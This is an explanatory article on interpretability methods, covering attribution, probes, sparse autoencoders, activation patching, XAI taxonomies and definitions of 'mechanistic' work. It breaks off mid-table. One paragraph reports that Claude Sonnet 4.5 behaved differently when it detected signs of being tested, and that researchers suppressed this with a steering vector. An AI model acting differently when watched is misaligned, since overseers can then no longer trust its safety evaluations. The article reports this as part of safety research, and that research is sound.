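# Taxonomies of interpretability methods and benchmarks for evaluating them

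## What do interpretability methods produce, and why is it hard to check?

Interpretability is the study of what trained machine-learning models have learned and why they behave as they do. Developers choose a model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the output, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Researchers have therefore developed many interpretability methods, which are procedures that take a trained model and return an account of its behaviour or internals. Much of the older work is called "explainable AI", or XAI. Because the accounts differ in kind, people who use them need a way to sort the methods. They also need a way to tell good accounts from bad ones, which is difficult.

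One unfinished sentence can illustrate the variety of what interpretability methods produce: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use it as an example of indirect object identification, a task in which a language model has to name the person who receives something. The usual test subject is GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran it on 100,000 sentences of this type. It ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. These results show that the model can do the task, but not how it does it.

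GPT-2 small splits the text into tokens (roughly, words) and turns each into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then update these lists in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and another block that transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input, unlike its trained parameters. Finally, the model converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

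### What each method returns for the sentence

An input attribution gives each word of the sentence a score for its influence on the output. The most direct way to get one is to erase a word and run the model again. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that the plain version of this is not very informative for language models, because so many things go into the choice of a next word. They found that one common attribution method usually puts the highest score on the word just before the gap. In the apple sentence that word is "to", which may explain why a name follows but hardly why the name is Mary. Their remedy is to ask why the model chose one word instead of another. If *q*(Mary | *x*) is the model's output for "Mary" given the full sentence *x*, and *x*₋ᵢ is the sentence with word *i* erased, the contrastive score of word *i* is

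*S*(*i*) = [*q*(Mary | *x*) − *q*(John | *x*)] − [*q*(Mary | *x*₋ᵢ) − *q*(John | *x*₋ᵢ)].

Suppose a model favors "Mary" over "John" by 3.5 given the whole sentence, but by 0.5 when the second "John" is removed. That "John" then gets a score of 3.0, the difference between the two. The method gives each word a score like this, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the words to its answer.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as which of the two names in a sentence occurs twice. The result is an accuracy figure for a given layer. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) trained a probe-like classifier on GPT-2 small's activations at layer 8 to predict whether the model was about to get such a sentence wrong. It reached an AUC of 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Probing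 Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take a good result to mean that the information is readable or extractable. This finding is limited because probing measures whether information is available in the activations, and a model may carry information that it never uses (*What do your logits know?*, 2026).

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few active "features" from a large learned dictionary. For the apple sentence, it returns a short list of active features with their strengths. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small for this task and found features that match individual names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a ready-made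 dictionary of 24,576 features, one of which was automatically labeled as being about giving or offering something to others. Its average strength was 2.75 when the model answered correctly and 1.19 when it did not.

None of this shows that a feature affects what the model does. To test that, researchers interfere with the model's computation. In ablation, they remove part of the model, or replace its output with a neutral value, and look at what changes. They have to choose the neutral value carefully. Wang and colleagues found that setting an attention head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on its usual average. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps information about the grammar but removes information about which name appears twice.

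Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which for the apple sentence goes as follows. Run the model on a variant, say one in which Mary does the giving, and save its activations. Run it on the original sentence, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the saved value. Then measure how far Mary's lead over John has shrunk. If it has shrunk a lot, the head carries something that differs between the two sentences. The choice of variant therefore decides what the experiment can find:

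| Variant of "Mary and John … John gave an apple to" | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Both the identity and the position of the right name |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | The identity of the right name (its position stays the same) |
| Mary and John … Alice gave | Whatever depends on a name occurring twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | All the parts that matter for the task |

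What patching shows also depends on its direction. Patching from the variant into the original shows which parts the model needs to keep its answer, while patching from the original into the variant shows which parts are enough to bring the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. For example, if either of two heads can supply the name, disrupting one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the answer back.

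Wang and colleagues ran many such experiments, working backwards from the logits, and arrived at a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the task. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this signal to steer attention away from both occurrences of "John". A last group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output. The model kept 87% of its average lead for the right name when they ablated everything outside the circuit.

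The remaining kind of output is a written description, now often produced by another language model. It may describe the behaviour ("the model picks the name that occurs only once") or a single component ("this head copies names"). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats each way of checking a description as a function that computes a score from the model, a set of inputs and the description. It reports that researchers have not agreed on which function to use.

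*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) groups these families by whether the evidence they supply is correlational, as with attribution and probing, or causal, as with interventions. It reserves the word "mechanistic" for causal work on internals, though the boundary is disputed. Researchers with access to activations can also steer a model, which means altering its activations, often by adding a vector, to change what it does.

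### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

GPT-2 small usually chooses the wrong name when a sentence has John giving away "the keys" rather than an apple. Moghadasi and Ghaderi discovered this by accident while testing the model on 300 sentences with eight different objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. One SAE feature was about 56 times stronger on the failures, and its automatic label was "cryptographic keys". An obvious hypothesis is that the word activates a concept from computer security, which then disrupts the choice of name.

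They tested the explanation by removing the feature. Accuracy on the keys sentences should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they repeated the analysis on four newly sampled sets of sentences, a different feature ranked first each time. They acknowledge that a single ablation at one layer does not rule out a cause that lies earlier in the model or is spread over several features. But the simple version of the explanation, which most readers would have accepted, is wrong.

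The case shows the difference between two easily confused properties, faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The keys story was plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations can't measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. For the same reason, they reject judging explanations against human-provided correct answers. Those answers reflect what the model should have done, but a method should also explain the model's mistakes.

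Usefulness is also distinct from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to justify its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Conversely, a complete printout of every activation in GPT-2 small would be perfectly faithful but would help almost nobody.

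### The missing answer key

One way to test an explanation is to compare it with the truth about which features matter. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right answer in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. Most evaluations aim to compare explanations with the features that influence the prediction, even where the model relies on something it should not.

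Explaining the apple sentence in terms of givers and receivers would fit English grammar but would be a poor account of GPT-2 small. In English, Mary is the answer because John is the giver. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model relies on repetition, so they inserted a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, which made both names occur twice. John was still the giver, but the model now ranked John above Mary 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John again instead, the figure was 0.4%.

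For most trained models, nobody has the second kind of truth. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, which rules out a direct check. Makelov and colleagues point out that nobody can compare the features an SAE learns with the "true" ones, because SAEs are trained in order to find those. Every test in the field therefore relies on a substitute, and each substitute can mislead in a different way.

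The most common check is to intervene on the model and measure the effect. If a circuit is responsible for a behaviour, the behaviour should persist when the rest of the model is removed and weaken when the circuit is removed. Yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because previously inactive heads took over. That small drop could be misread as evidence that name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues also found that a smaller circuit, without these backup heads, matched the full model's behaviour about as well as theirs did. Interventions are better at refuting an explanation than at singling out one from several that fit the results.

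Another substitute is an answer that researchers plant themselves. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, so that they could count how many of its connections each method recovers. This gives a definite right answer, but the model is artificial, which may matter a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped investigators uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. On behaviours that nobody had planted, none of the three improved predictions of what the model would do when the prompt changed.

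Using a well-studied result such as the 26-head circuit as ground truth for natural models has become risky now that language models carry out interpretability research. A system that "rediscovers" the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a reply in which GPT-5, asked about this circuit, lists its main groups of heads by layer and number, though it credits the work to the wrong organisation.

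The last substitute is to measure whether a person, or another AI system, performs better with the explanation than without it. Yin and Neubig showed people the beginning of a text and asked which of two words GPT-2 was more likely to have produced, and contrastive attributions improved their guesses. This test comes closest to measuring what explanations are for, but the system with the random highlights could also pass it.

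### What a taxonomy and a benchmark add

Barez and colleagues criticize researchers for often validating their methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing, and note that basic terms such as "feature" and "concept" have no settled use. A taxonomy, or systematic classification, is partly a response to this confusion over terms. It also helps users choose a method. Someone who wants to know which entry on a form changed a credit score needs only an attribution, while someone who wants to delete one capability and leave the others intact has to locate it inside the model. A taxonomy keeps comparisons fair too, because a probe's accuracy and a circuit diagram answer different questions. Finally, it can expose gaps in research. For example, Barez and colleagues define concepts to include those that humans have no name for, which makes it clear that most research has dealt only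 with named ones.

A benchmark compares methods numerically by holding everything else constant. *MIB*, by Mueller and colleagues, fixes the tasks, the models and the altered sentences used for patching. It also has a private test set with names and objects that are not in the public data. Different research groups can then submit methods and compare their scores directly.

The value of a benchmark's scores depends on what its designers chose to reward. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this, calling a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Theirs rewards locating components and variables precisely, so an excellent written description of a name mover would score nothing. The choice of altered sentences also matters. They point out that if the variant replaces one of the names with a random one, the method explains why the model prefers Mary to that random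 name instead of why it prefers Mary to John.

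## How have explainable-AI methods been classified?

Most taxonomies of explainable AI sort methods along four axes: whether the model is interpretable by design or explained after training, whether the explanation covers one prediction or the whole model, whether the method works on any model or only certain kinds, and what form the explanation takes. Researchers developed these axes mainly for classifiers and risk scores, before language models became the usual subject.

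*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatics did die less often, but only because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

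### The standard axes

If the pneumonia model is a short list of points, with some added for age and some subtracted for asthma, a doctor can see the problem by reading the list. Such a model is interpretable by design, or "ante hoc". Understanding a large neural network requires a post-hoc method, which explains the trained model without changing it. Lipton's essay gives the best-known version of this distinction, between transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) points out that Biran and Cotton drew much the same distinction in 2017 under other names.

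Lipton also found three ideas behind the word "transparency". A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it always settles on a single solution. A linear model is algorithmically transparent but can lack the other two properties. Nobody can simulate one with thousands of inputs, and its weights may be misleading. For example, the weight on vaccination in a flu model can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or immune deficiency. Lipton therefore rejects the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks.

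A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local one covers a single prediction. Partial dependence plots are global. To make one for asthma, mark every patient in the dataset as asthmatic and average the model's predictions, then repeat with every patient marked as free of asthma. If *f* is the model, *a* the asthma value and *x*ₖ the other inputs of patient *k*, the plot shows

PD(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σₖ *f*(*a*, *x*ₖ)

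for *n* patients. Flipping the asthma value for one patient only gives the local counterpart, an individual conditional expectation plot. The two can tell different stories. If asthma lowers the predicted risk for old patients and raises it for young ones, the average may be close to zero.

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, argues that the distinction between explaining a whole model and explaining a single prediction also makes sense for interpretable models. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million endpoints, too many for anyone to take in, but a single prediction involves only 20 questions.

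Both kinds of plot need only the model's outputs, so they are model-agnostic. They would work on a neural network, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) or a commercial score whose workings are undisclosed. A model-specific method uses the internals of a particular kind of model. A gradient saliency map, for instance, gives input *i* the score |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. This works for neural networks but not for decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) starts from Lipton's post-hoc category and divides it into model-agnostic and model-specific methods.

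The form of the output is the least settled axis. A method could report the effect of asthma as a number, draw it as a bar, state it as a rule ("IF asthma AND under 60 THEN low risk") or show similar patients who survived. Lipton lists text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example as common post-hoc approaches. This list mixes two axes, as later taxonomies also do. "Local" describes how much an explanation covers, so a local explanation can also be a picture.

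### Should people build interpretable models instead?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin turned the first axis into a dispute about which kind of model people should build. As Speith summarises her argument, high-stakes decisions should not rest on opaque models at all, because post-hoc explanations do not necessarily represent what the model is doing. They therefore cannot reliably show whether a decision rested on valid criteria, or who is responsible for a bad one. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, therefore put its faithfulness at 100%. A post-hoc explanation of the pneumonia model might leave out asthma and falsely reassure the doctor, but the list of points could not leave it out because the list is the model.

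The main objection to interpretable models is that they are usually less accurate than opaque ones such as deep neural networks, which Speith reports as a common view. Rudin denies that this trade-off holds in general, and argues that interpretable models can handle most, if not all, machine-learning problems given enough time and expertise. That claim is hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on too little time or expertise. It is much easier to test one problem at a time, by building the best interpretable model available and comparing its accuracy with that of an opaque model. If the two are equally accurate, there is little reason to prefer the opaque one.

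Choosing a type of model classed as "interpretable" does not guarantee a model that people can understand. Three years before Rudin's paper, Lipton pointed out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to compete with neural networks, and that these inputs may no longer mean anything to a reader. In his own work, linear models approached the performance of recurrent neural networks only when they were no longer decomposable. Speith notes that trees and rule lists are understandable only while they are small, and that large ones may themselves need post-hoc methods.

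Speith also argues that Rudin's criticism mostly concerns model-agnostic methods, since model-specific ones at least draw on the model's internals. He suggests grading methods by how faithful they are instead of rejecting them all. His argument seems only partly convincing, because access to the internals makes a faithful explanation possible but doesn't ensure one. The "cryptographic keys" account of GPT-2 small's errors came from the model's own activations and was still wrong.

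Lipton's essay gives some support to both camps. He warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to disguise discrimination. But he also warns against giving up predictive power just to win doctors' trust, if better predictions would improve patient care.

Rudin's case is strongest when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful facts, as in credit or parole decisions. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO used logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and cited interpretability as a reason. The case is much weaker for language models, because nobody has found a short list of rules that can produce fluent text.

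### How the taxonomies multiplied

Large surveys built the basic distinctions into broader schemes between 2018 and 2020. Adadi and Berrada covered 381 papers in 2018. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 and sorted the literature itself into reviews, theoretical notions, new methods and evaluations. By 2021 there were enough competing taxonomies of methods to need a review of their own. Speith knew of six from that year alone. He examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy:

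| Type | Sorts methods by | Typical categories | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | How they extract information | Perturbing inputs, using the model's structure, combining other explanations | Leaves out what the user receives |
| Result-based | What they produce | Feature importance, surrogate models, examples | Leaves out how the method works |
| Conceptual | Several separate dimensions | Stage, scope, applicability to different models | Technical focus; dimensions can pile up |
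| Mixed | Stage and applicability, then a blend of the rest | Simplification, feature relevance, visual, local | Categories overlap |

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. Researchers can build one by perturbing inputs or by using the original's structure, so Speith thinks that neither how a method works nor what it produces is enough to classify it. He also argues that conceptual taxonomies suit computer scientists better than, say, psychologists, who may care more about how an explanation aids understanding. Adding dimensions can help, but one list by Sokol and Flach has more than 30, which is too many to give an overview.

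Speith criticizes the mixed type most harshly. Its diagrams place "visual" and "local" beside "feature relevance", as if a method could belong to only one of them. Some of these taxonomies also have no place for visual or local explanations among model-specific methods, although gradient heatmaps are commonly visual, local and model-specific. Speith still considers the mixed type best for newcomers, because the papers that use it cover so many methods.

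He proposes three remedies. The first is a merged taxonomy, which keeps the separate dimensions of the conceptual type and adds functioning, result and output format. A method can take several values on one dimension, so it can be classified under both surrogate and feature importance. The second is a searchable database that records where each method falls. The third is a decision tree of practical questions, starting with whether a system already exists or is still to be designed. The same method may appear at the end of several branches, since it can serve several purposes.

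Schwalbe and Finzel had already attempted a merger on a larger scale. They analysed more than 70 surveys published between 2010 and early 2021, discussed over 50 of them in detail, identified terms that meant the same thing and arranged the result in the order in which someone would build an explanation system. The top level has three divisions:

- **Problem definition:** the task, and how interpretable the model is to begin with.
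- **Properties of the explanator**, their term for the component that produces explanations: its input, its output, its interactivity and any mathematical constraints on it.
- **Metrics**, which they divide by how much human involvement the measurement needs, following Doshi-Velez and Kim.

Much of the variety in the merged taxonomies was only in the wording. For example, "model-agnostic", "pedagogical" and "black-box" all describe methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Schwalbe and Finzel also add intermediate cases to the usual pairs. Two kinds of model fall between interpretable and post-hoc: "blended" models, which are partly readable, and "self-explaining" models, which output an explanation along with each prediction. Methods that need some intermediate outputs but not the full architecture fall between model-agnostic and model-specific.

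They also separate the content of an explanation from its presentation. Feature importance is content, and a heatmap is one way of presenting it. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, focused on presentation. They reviewed more than 200 articles and classified methods by five criteria: scope, stage, problem type, input data and output format. They added the last criterion, which can be numerical, rules, textual, visual or mixed. For example, they classified a method called Feature Tweaking as numerical because it returns the size of the change that would move an input into another class, even though the random forests it explains consist of rules.

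Grouping methods by the format of their explanations is convenient for someone who already knows which format the users need, such as a sentence. However, the boundaries between formats are not always clear. Vilone and Longo illustrate numerical explanations with bar plots and surface charts, and rules with a decision tree diagram. Whether such an explanation counts as visual seems to depend partly on the software that displays it.

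### Four methods under two schemes

Four well-known methods make the difficulties concrete. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by removing random parts of the input, recording the model's outputs and fitting a small linear model to them. If *z* is an altered input, with *z*ᵢ = 1 where part *i* is present and 0 where it is missing, LIME chooses the coefficients β to minimise

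Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − (β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ*z*ᵢ)]²,

where π(*z*) gives more weight to inputs close to the original. It also keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. The coefficients are the explanation.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose the predicted risk is 10% with no information about the patient, 20% with age alone, 8% with asthma alone and 14% with both. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its score is +8. Asthma subtracts 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its score is −4. The scores add up to the 4-point difference between 10% and 14%.

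The third method is the gradient saliency map. The fourth is the concept bottleneck model, a network that first estimates human-named concepts, such as "fluid in the lungs" in an X-ray, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone.

The table below compares Schwalbe and Finzel's merged scheme with Vilone and Longo's output-format scheme. The semantic bottleneck network stands in for the concept bottleneck model because it is Schwalbe and Finzel's closest entry. In the right-hand column, LIME's format comes from Speith's account of Vilone and Longo's scheme, and the last two entries are based on Vilone and Longo's definitions.

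| Method | Merged scheme | Output-format scheme |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, local; visual; feature importance or contrastive | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, local; mixed |
| SHAP | The same row as LIME | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, global; numerical |
| Gradient saliency map | Post-hoc, model-specific, local; visual; feature importance | Post-hoc, model-specific, local; visual |
| Concept bottleneck model | Self-explaining; symbolic; feature importance | Ante hoc; numerical, textual or mixed |

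SHAP is local and visual in one scheme but global and numerical in the other. Both entries are defensible because they describe ways of using SHAP as much as the method itself. The calculation above explains the model's output for one patient, but an analyst can also average the scores over many patients to describe the whole model, and can report them as numbers or plot them.

The merged scheme classifies LIME and SHAP identically, even though they compute different things. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. LIME's coefficients need not, and they depend on how the user defines "close to the original". The scheme doesn't record these differences, which would matter to a user choosing between the two. It also classifies saliency maps almost the same way, except that they need gradients. All three methods can produce similar-looking heatmaps for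 an image, but LIME measures the effect of removing whole patches, while a gradient describes the effect of an extremely small change in each pixel. For a yes-or-no input, such as whether a patient has asthma, such a small change does not correspond to any real patient.

The concept bottleneck model fits more than one category. Its final step can be a readable formula, which suggests a blended model, but it also outputs concepts along with its answer, which makes it self-explaining. Schwalbe and Finzel list semantic bottleneck networks as self-explaining but describe them as following a post-hoc approach, because researchers build them by modifying a trained network. However, they define post-hoc methods as leaving the trained model unchanged.

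Speith's merged taxonomy still has some of these problems. Earlier taxonomies disagreed about how to classify counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to an input would change the output, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a user-defined concept, such as stripes for "zebra". Speith assigns both to feature relevance. This resolves the disagreement but groups two quite different methods together, and he suggests subcategories to separate them.

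### Do taxonomies help anyone choose a method?

There is little evidence that taxonomies help people choose better explanation methods. Vilone and Longo present their scheme as a practical tool for selecting explanations, but they do not test whether it leads to better choices. Speith argues that each type of taxonomy suits a particular audience but offers no empirical evidence. To show that their scheme is practical, Schwalbe and Finzel used it to classify more than 50 methods. None of them reports a direct test, which would give people the same problem with and without a taxonomy and compare the methods they pick.

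IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolbox organises eight methods as a tree of questions that a user might ask. It shows that a taxonomy can structure working software, but not that users get more suitable explanations as a result.

Speith's comparison of taxonomies found a case in which experts classify the same methods differently, and such disagreement makes it hard to use a taxonomy to choose a method. Two of the taxonomies he reviewed distinguish methods that perturb inputs from methods that use gradients or other model structure. McDermid and colleagues class Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs, as gradient-based, and DeepLIFT, another attribution method, as perturbation-based. Samek and Müller do the reverse.

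## What makes a method mechanistic, and how are such methods sorted?

Researchers use "mechanistic" both for a kind of evidence and for a group of people, so they often disagree about which methods deserve the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word:

- **Narrow technical:** work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning how some internal quantities determine others.
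- **Broad technical:** any work that describes a model's activations or weights.
- **Narrow cultural:** work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community, many of whom came to the subject through concern about AI risk.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research, especially on language models.

Their example of a mechanism is the induction head. Given the letters ABABA, a language model can predict B because some attention heads locate an earlier A and others attend to the letter that followed it. An experiment showing that the prediction fails when these heads are disabled is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, while a plot of what the heads attend to is mechanistic only in the broad sense.

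Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must trace the whole causal path from input to output. The account of induction heads would then fall short, because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it turns the attended letter into a prediction. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also require an end-to-end account, and they want explanations to concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it and be falsifiable.

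### Two criteria and some hard cases

Barez and colleagues use two criteria that together come close to the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". An analysis must study the model's internals, such as its activations, components or parameters, and it must support causal claims through interventions such as ablation, patching or steering.

The criteria classify how researchers use a tool more than the tool itself. A plain probe, for example, meets only the first criterion, since the model may not use the information the probe detects. But if researchers remove the direction the probe found, and the model then starts producing the wrong name in the apple sentence, the same probe has become part of a mechanistic analysis.

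Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, make the same distinction for attention heads. They classify plotting attention patterns as post-hoc explanation and ablating a head as mechanistic. The experiments they review show why the difference is important. In one, very different attention patterns produced identical predictions. In another, removing some heads with high average attention barely affected performance, while some inconspicuous heads were critical.

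Input attribution is not mechanistic either, but for a different reason. Erasing a word from the apple sentence is an intervention that changes the output, but the method does not examine the model's internals.

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that it fails their criteria, since it traces outputs to training data and ignores the model's internal computation. They cover it anyway because researchers increasingly use mechanistic analysis to form hypotheses about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check them. They call causal abstraction, which tests whether a model's internal computation matches a hypothesised algorithm, "arguably mechanistic", but do not cover it in depth because it needs a different theoretical framework.

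Attribution patching, a popular method, is harder to classify. It uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would show for every component at once. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that such estimates are technically not causal, because the method doesn't change the components. Barez and colleagues nevertheless include circuit discovery based on attribution patching among the mainstream mechanistic methods.

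The other is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Mueller and colleagues call correlational. By the two criteria, an SAE without an intervention should be classified the same way as a plain probe. Yet Barez and colleagues give SAEs as an example of mechanistic methods and probes as an example of concept-based ones. Their survey sets out to make the terms precise, but it moves between the narrow and broad technical senses, since it also contains a looser definition that requires only that researchers examine the internal computations in relation to behaviour.

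### Families of methods and programmes of research

The survey's main classification has four families:

| Family | Examples | What researchers do | Good for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Benchmarks, red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful outputs) | Examine outputs for chosen inputs | Broad, cheap monitoring | Does not reveal internal computation |
| Input attribution | SHAP, saliency maps | Find the inputs that most influence the output | Auditing and debugging | Does not show how the model uses those inputs |
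| Concept-based | Probes, concept bottleneck models | Look for human-readable concepts in the model, or build it around them | Locating information, early detection | Not mechanistic without an intervention |
| Mechanistic | Circuits, SAEs | Analyse internal computation and causal structure | Explaining how a behaviour arises, targeted changes | Expensive and often incomplete |

A reader can predict from a method's family roughly how many resources it needs and how strong a claim it can support. Barez and colleagues recommend the less resource-intensive families for much everyday work, but consider mechanistic analysis necessary for tasks such as finding intentions that a model's outputs hide or verifying that a model lacks a capability. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. Mechanistic analysis may also struggle to prove absence because,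 as the survey acknowledges, it often finds only some of the mechanisms behind a behaviour.

Barez and colleagues also describe six research orientations, each a programme with its own goals and assumptions. The same method can serve several orientations.

| Orientation | Goal | Typical tools | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety results without full understanding | Steering vectors, probes, behavioural tests | Performance on proxy tasks |
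| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding of a model | Circuit discovery with increasingly strict checks | Faithful explanations that allow people to simulate the model |
| Developmental | Explaining how representations and abilities form during training | Mathematical theories of learning, comparison of training checkpoints | Signs of sudden transitions that match the formation of mechanisms |
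| Across time | Predicting and controlling later behaviour through training | Tracking over the training run, changes to the training data | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions |
| Introspective | Getting models to explain themselves | Training models to report on their own internals | Agreement between the reports and the actual mechanisms |
| Automated | Analysing large models at scale | Language-model agents, automated circuit discovery | Coverage, robustness and faithfulness |

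Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the pragmatic orientation. The model behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested, which made its safety evaluations harder to interpret. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and observed how it then behaved. They did not need to know how the awareness worked. A researcher with an ambitious orientation would treat that as the main question, because a partial account cannot rule out other hidden mechanisms.

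Knowing researchers' orientation helps a reader predict what standard they will apply to their own results, but is less helpful for predicting their methods. Pragmatic researchers will use ordinary prompting if it works, and anyone can ask a model to explain itself in a chat window without access to its activations. Neither method would meet the survey's criteria for mechanistic analysis. The survey also rates the orientations. For example, it rates the ambitious one "high" for robustness to deception but "low" for scalability, and the introspective one the reverse. These ratings are judgements, and nobody has measured the orientations against one another.

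### Sorting by the part studied or the technique used

Mueller and colleagues propose to sort methods by their mediator, which is the internal quantity through which the input affects the output. To measure a mediator's importance, researchers usually compute its indirect effect:

IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂)).

Here *m* is the output measure, *x* the input, *z*₁ the mediator's normal value and *z*₂ the value researchers put in its place. Suppose Mary's lead over John is 3.5 in a normal run and 1.5 when researchers overwrite one attention head's output. The head's indirect effect is then 2.0.

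Possible mediators include whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, and directions in activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons' activations, such as *d* = α*a*ᵢ + β*a*ⱼ + …, where *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*. Directions are useful because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words and the names of animals.

The choice of mediator determines how researchers can search for it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so researchers can easily test them one at a time, but they can't test all of the about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to train something to find them. They can train a probe if they have labelled examples, or use an alignment search if they have a hypothesis about the algorithm. An SAE needs neither, but researchers then have to work out what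 its features mean.

This scheme is the most practical of those discussed here because it connects the choice of method to a goal. Mueller and colleagues suggest searching through heads or layers to find out where something happens, and using an alignment search over subspaces (sets of directions) to test a definite hypothesis about the algorithm. They recommend starting with an unsupervised method, such as an SAE, to explain a behaviour when there is no strong hypothesis.

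The scheme also lets a reader predict what a search might miss. A supervised search finds only the kind of thing researchers thought to look for. For example, one group studied a model trained on the board game Othello and assumed that it represented the pieces as black and white. Later work found that the model represents them as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", which swap with every turn. A search for single directions can also miss things, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle, which needs two dimensions.

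However, a causally important mediator isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. Mueller and colleagues cite a finding that the locations identified by causal tracing, a form of activation patching, were not the best places to edit a model.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, cross the boundary between explainable AI and mechanistic work. They sort methods by what receives the credit for an output: input features, training examples or model components. They then show that the same three techniques recur in each group:

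| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
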